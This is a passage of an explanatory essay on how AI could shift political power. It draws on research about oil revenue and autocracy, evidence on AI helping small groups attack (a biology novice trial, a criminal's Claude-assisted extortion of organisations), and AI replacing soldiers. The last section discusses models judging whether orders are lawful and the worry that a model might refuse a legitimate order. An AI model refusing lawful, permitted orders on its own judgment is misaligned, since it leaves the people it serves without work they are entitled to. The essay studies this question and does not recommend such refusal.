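Economists cannot yet study a government funded by AI profits, so they look at governments funded by oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He proposed that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, pays for police and soldiers, and brings growth without the education and factory jobs that help people organise.

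Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing countries with one another can mislead. Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Denmark, but it was not a democracy before it found oil. They used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income rose. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

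Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or took a larger share. Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely only after that change.

State-controlled oil income seems to help autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that oil income destroys established democracies such as Norway's. This later finding explains the earlier disagreement over oil and democracy better than either side's original claim does.

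Private owners still receive most of the profits of American AI companies, much as they did with oil companies before the 1970s. Taxing those profits heavily could pay for support for people who had lost their jobs, but it would also create the kind of state income that has helped autocrats. An established democracy can probably take that risk. The oil evidence is more worrying for China, where the Party could take the profits without having to win an election.

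Drago and Laine may still be right that AGI would have a stronger effect than oil. A clear warning sign would be a government drawing a rising share of its revenue from AI companies while cutting spending on schools and making elections less competitive.

### Whether AI has armed small groups

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, a chemical plant and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people at the time, far fewer than the cult had hoped, and injured thousands. Much of the cult's difficulty was in producing and delivering the weapons, and an AI adviser might help with such problems.

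*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices were given a series of laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The novices with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the best models in December 2026.

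Attackers have used chatbots to prepare ordinary bombs. Police said the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. The blast caused only minor injuries to others, and he could have found similar information elsewhere.

Hacking provides stronger evidence. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a single criminal had used Claude to break into and extort at least 17 organisations, work that would normally have taken a team. Drones have also given small groups cheap and accurate weapons, but states often supply the most capable ones. The Houthis in Yemen drove much of the world's container shipping away from the Red Sea with drones and missiles largely from Iran.

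AI has therefore made serious cyberattacks possible for more people, but there is no public case of a group using it to acquire a weapon that could kill thousands. One AI-assisted attack with such a weapon, by people without expert training or a state's help, would overturn that judgement. An earlier warning would come if the laboratory trial were repeated with newer models and novices succeeded far more often.

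### Armies still need people to agree

Refusing orders can stop a government or a coup only if enough people refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow ordered the KGB's elite Alpha unit to prepare to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers would not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

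Russia's war in Ukraine shows that even an autocrat needs willing soldiers. When Putin called up 300,000 men in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. The government has since relied mainly on volunteers, whom it attracts with signing bonuses worth many months of ordinary wages.

Machines have begun to take soldiers' places at the front. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. People still drove the robots from a distance, repaired them and chose the targets. Any of them could have refused, so the attack reduced the risk to soldiers but still needed their consent.

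People's ability to refuse orders can also endanger a government. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that the Russian state had paid for, seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. Few regular soldiers joined the column or tried to stop it. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, called off the march after negotiations and died in a plane crash two months later. An automated army would have fought for whoever controlled its command system instead of standing aside, which could have kept Putin in power or removed him.

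If AI systems replace soldiers, some of the power to refuse orders could pass to the models and the companies that train them. The dispute over Claude's restrictions therefore matters beyond one company's sales. Davidson and colleagues want models that refuse to help with coups. The Pentagon's preferred contract would not permit a coup, because a coup is not a lawful use. But the model would have to judge what was lawful, and the appeals court accepted the government's fear that a model might refuse a legitimate order at the wrong moment.

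Amodei objected mainly that the technology was not reliable enough, and that argument for human soldiers will weaken as models improve. Governments do not yet have forces that can work without large numbers of people. The first serious sign of change would probably appear at home rather than on a battlefield, if a ruler used machines that a few dozen loyal operators could run to defend the capital.
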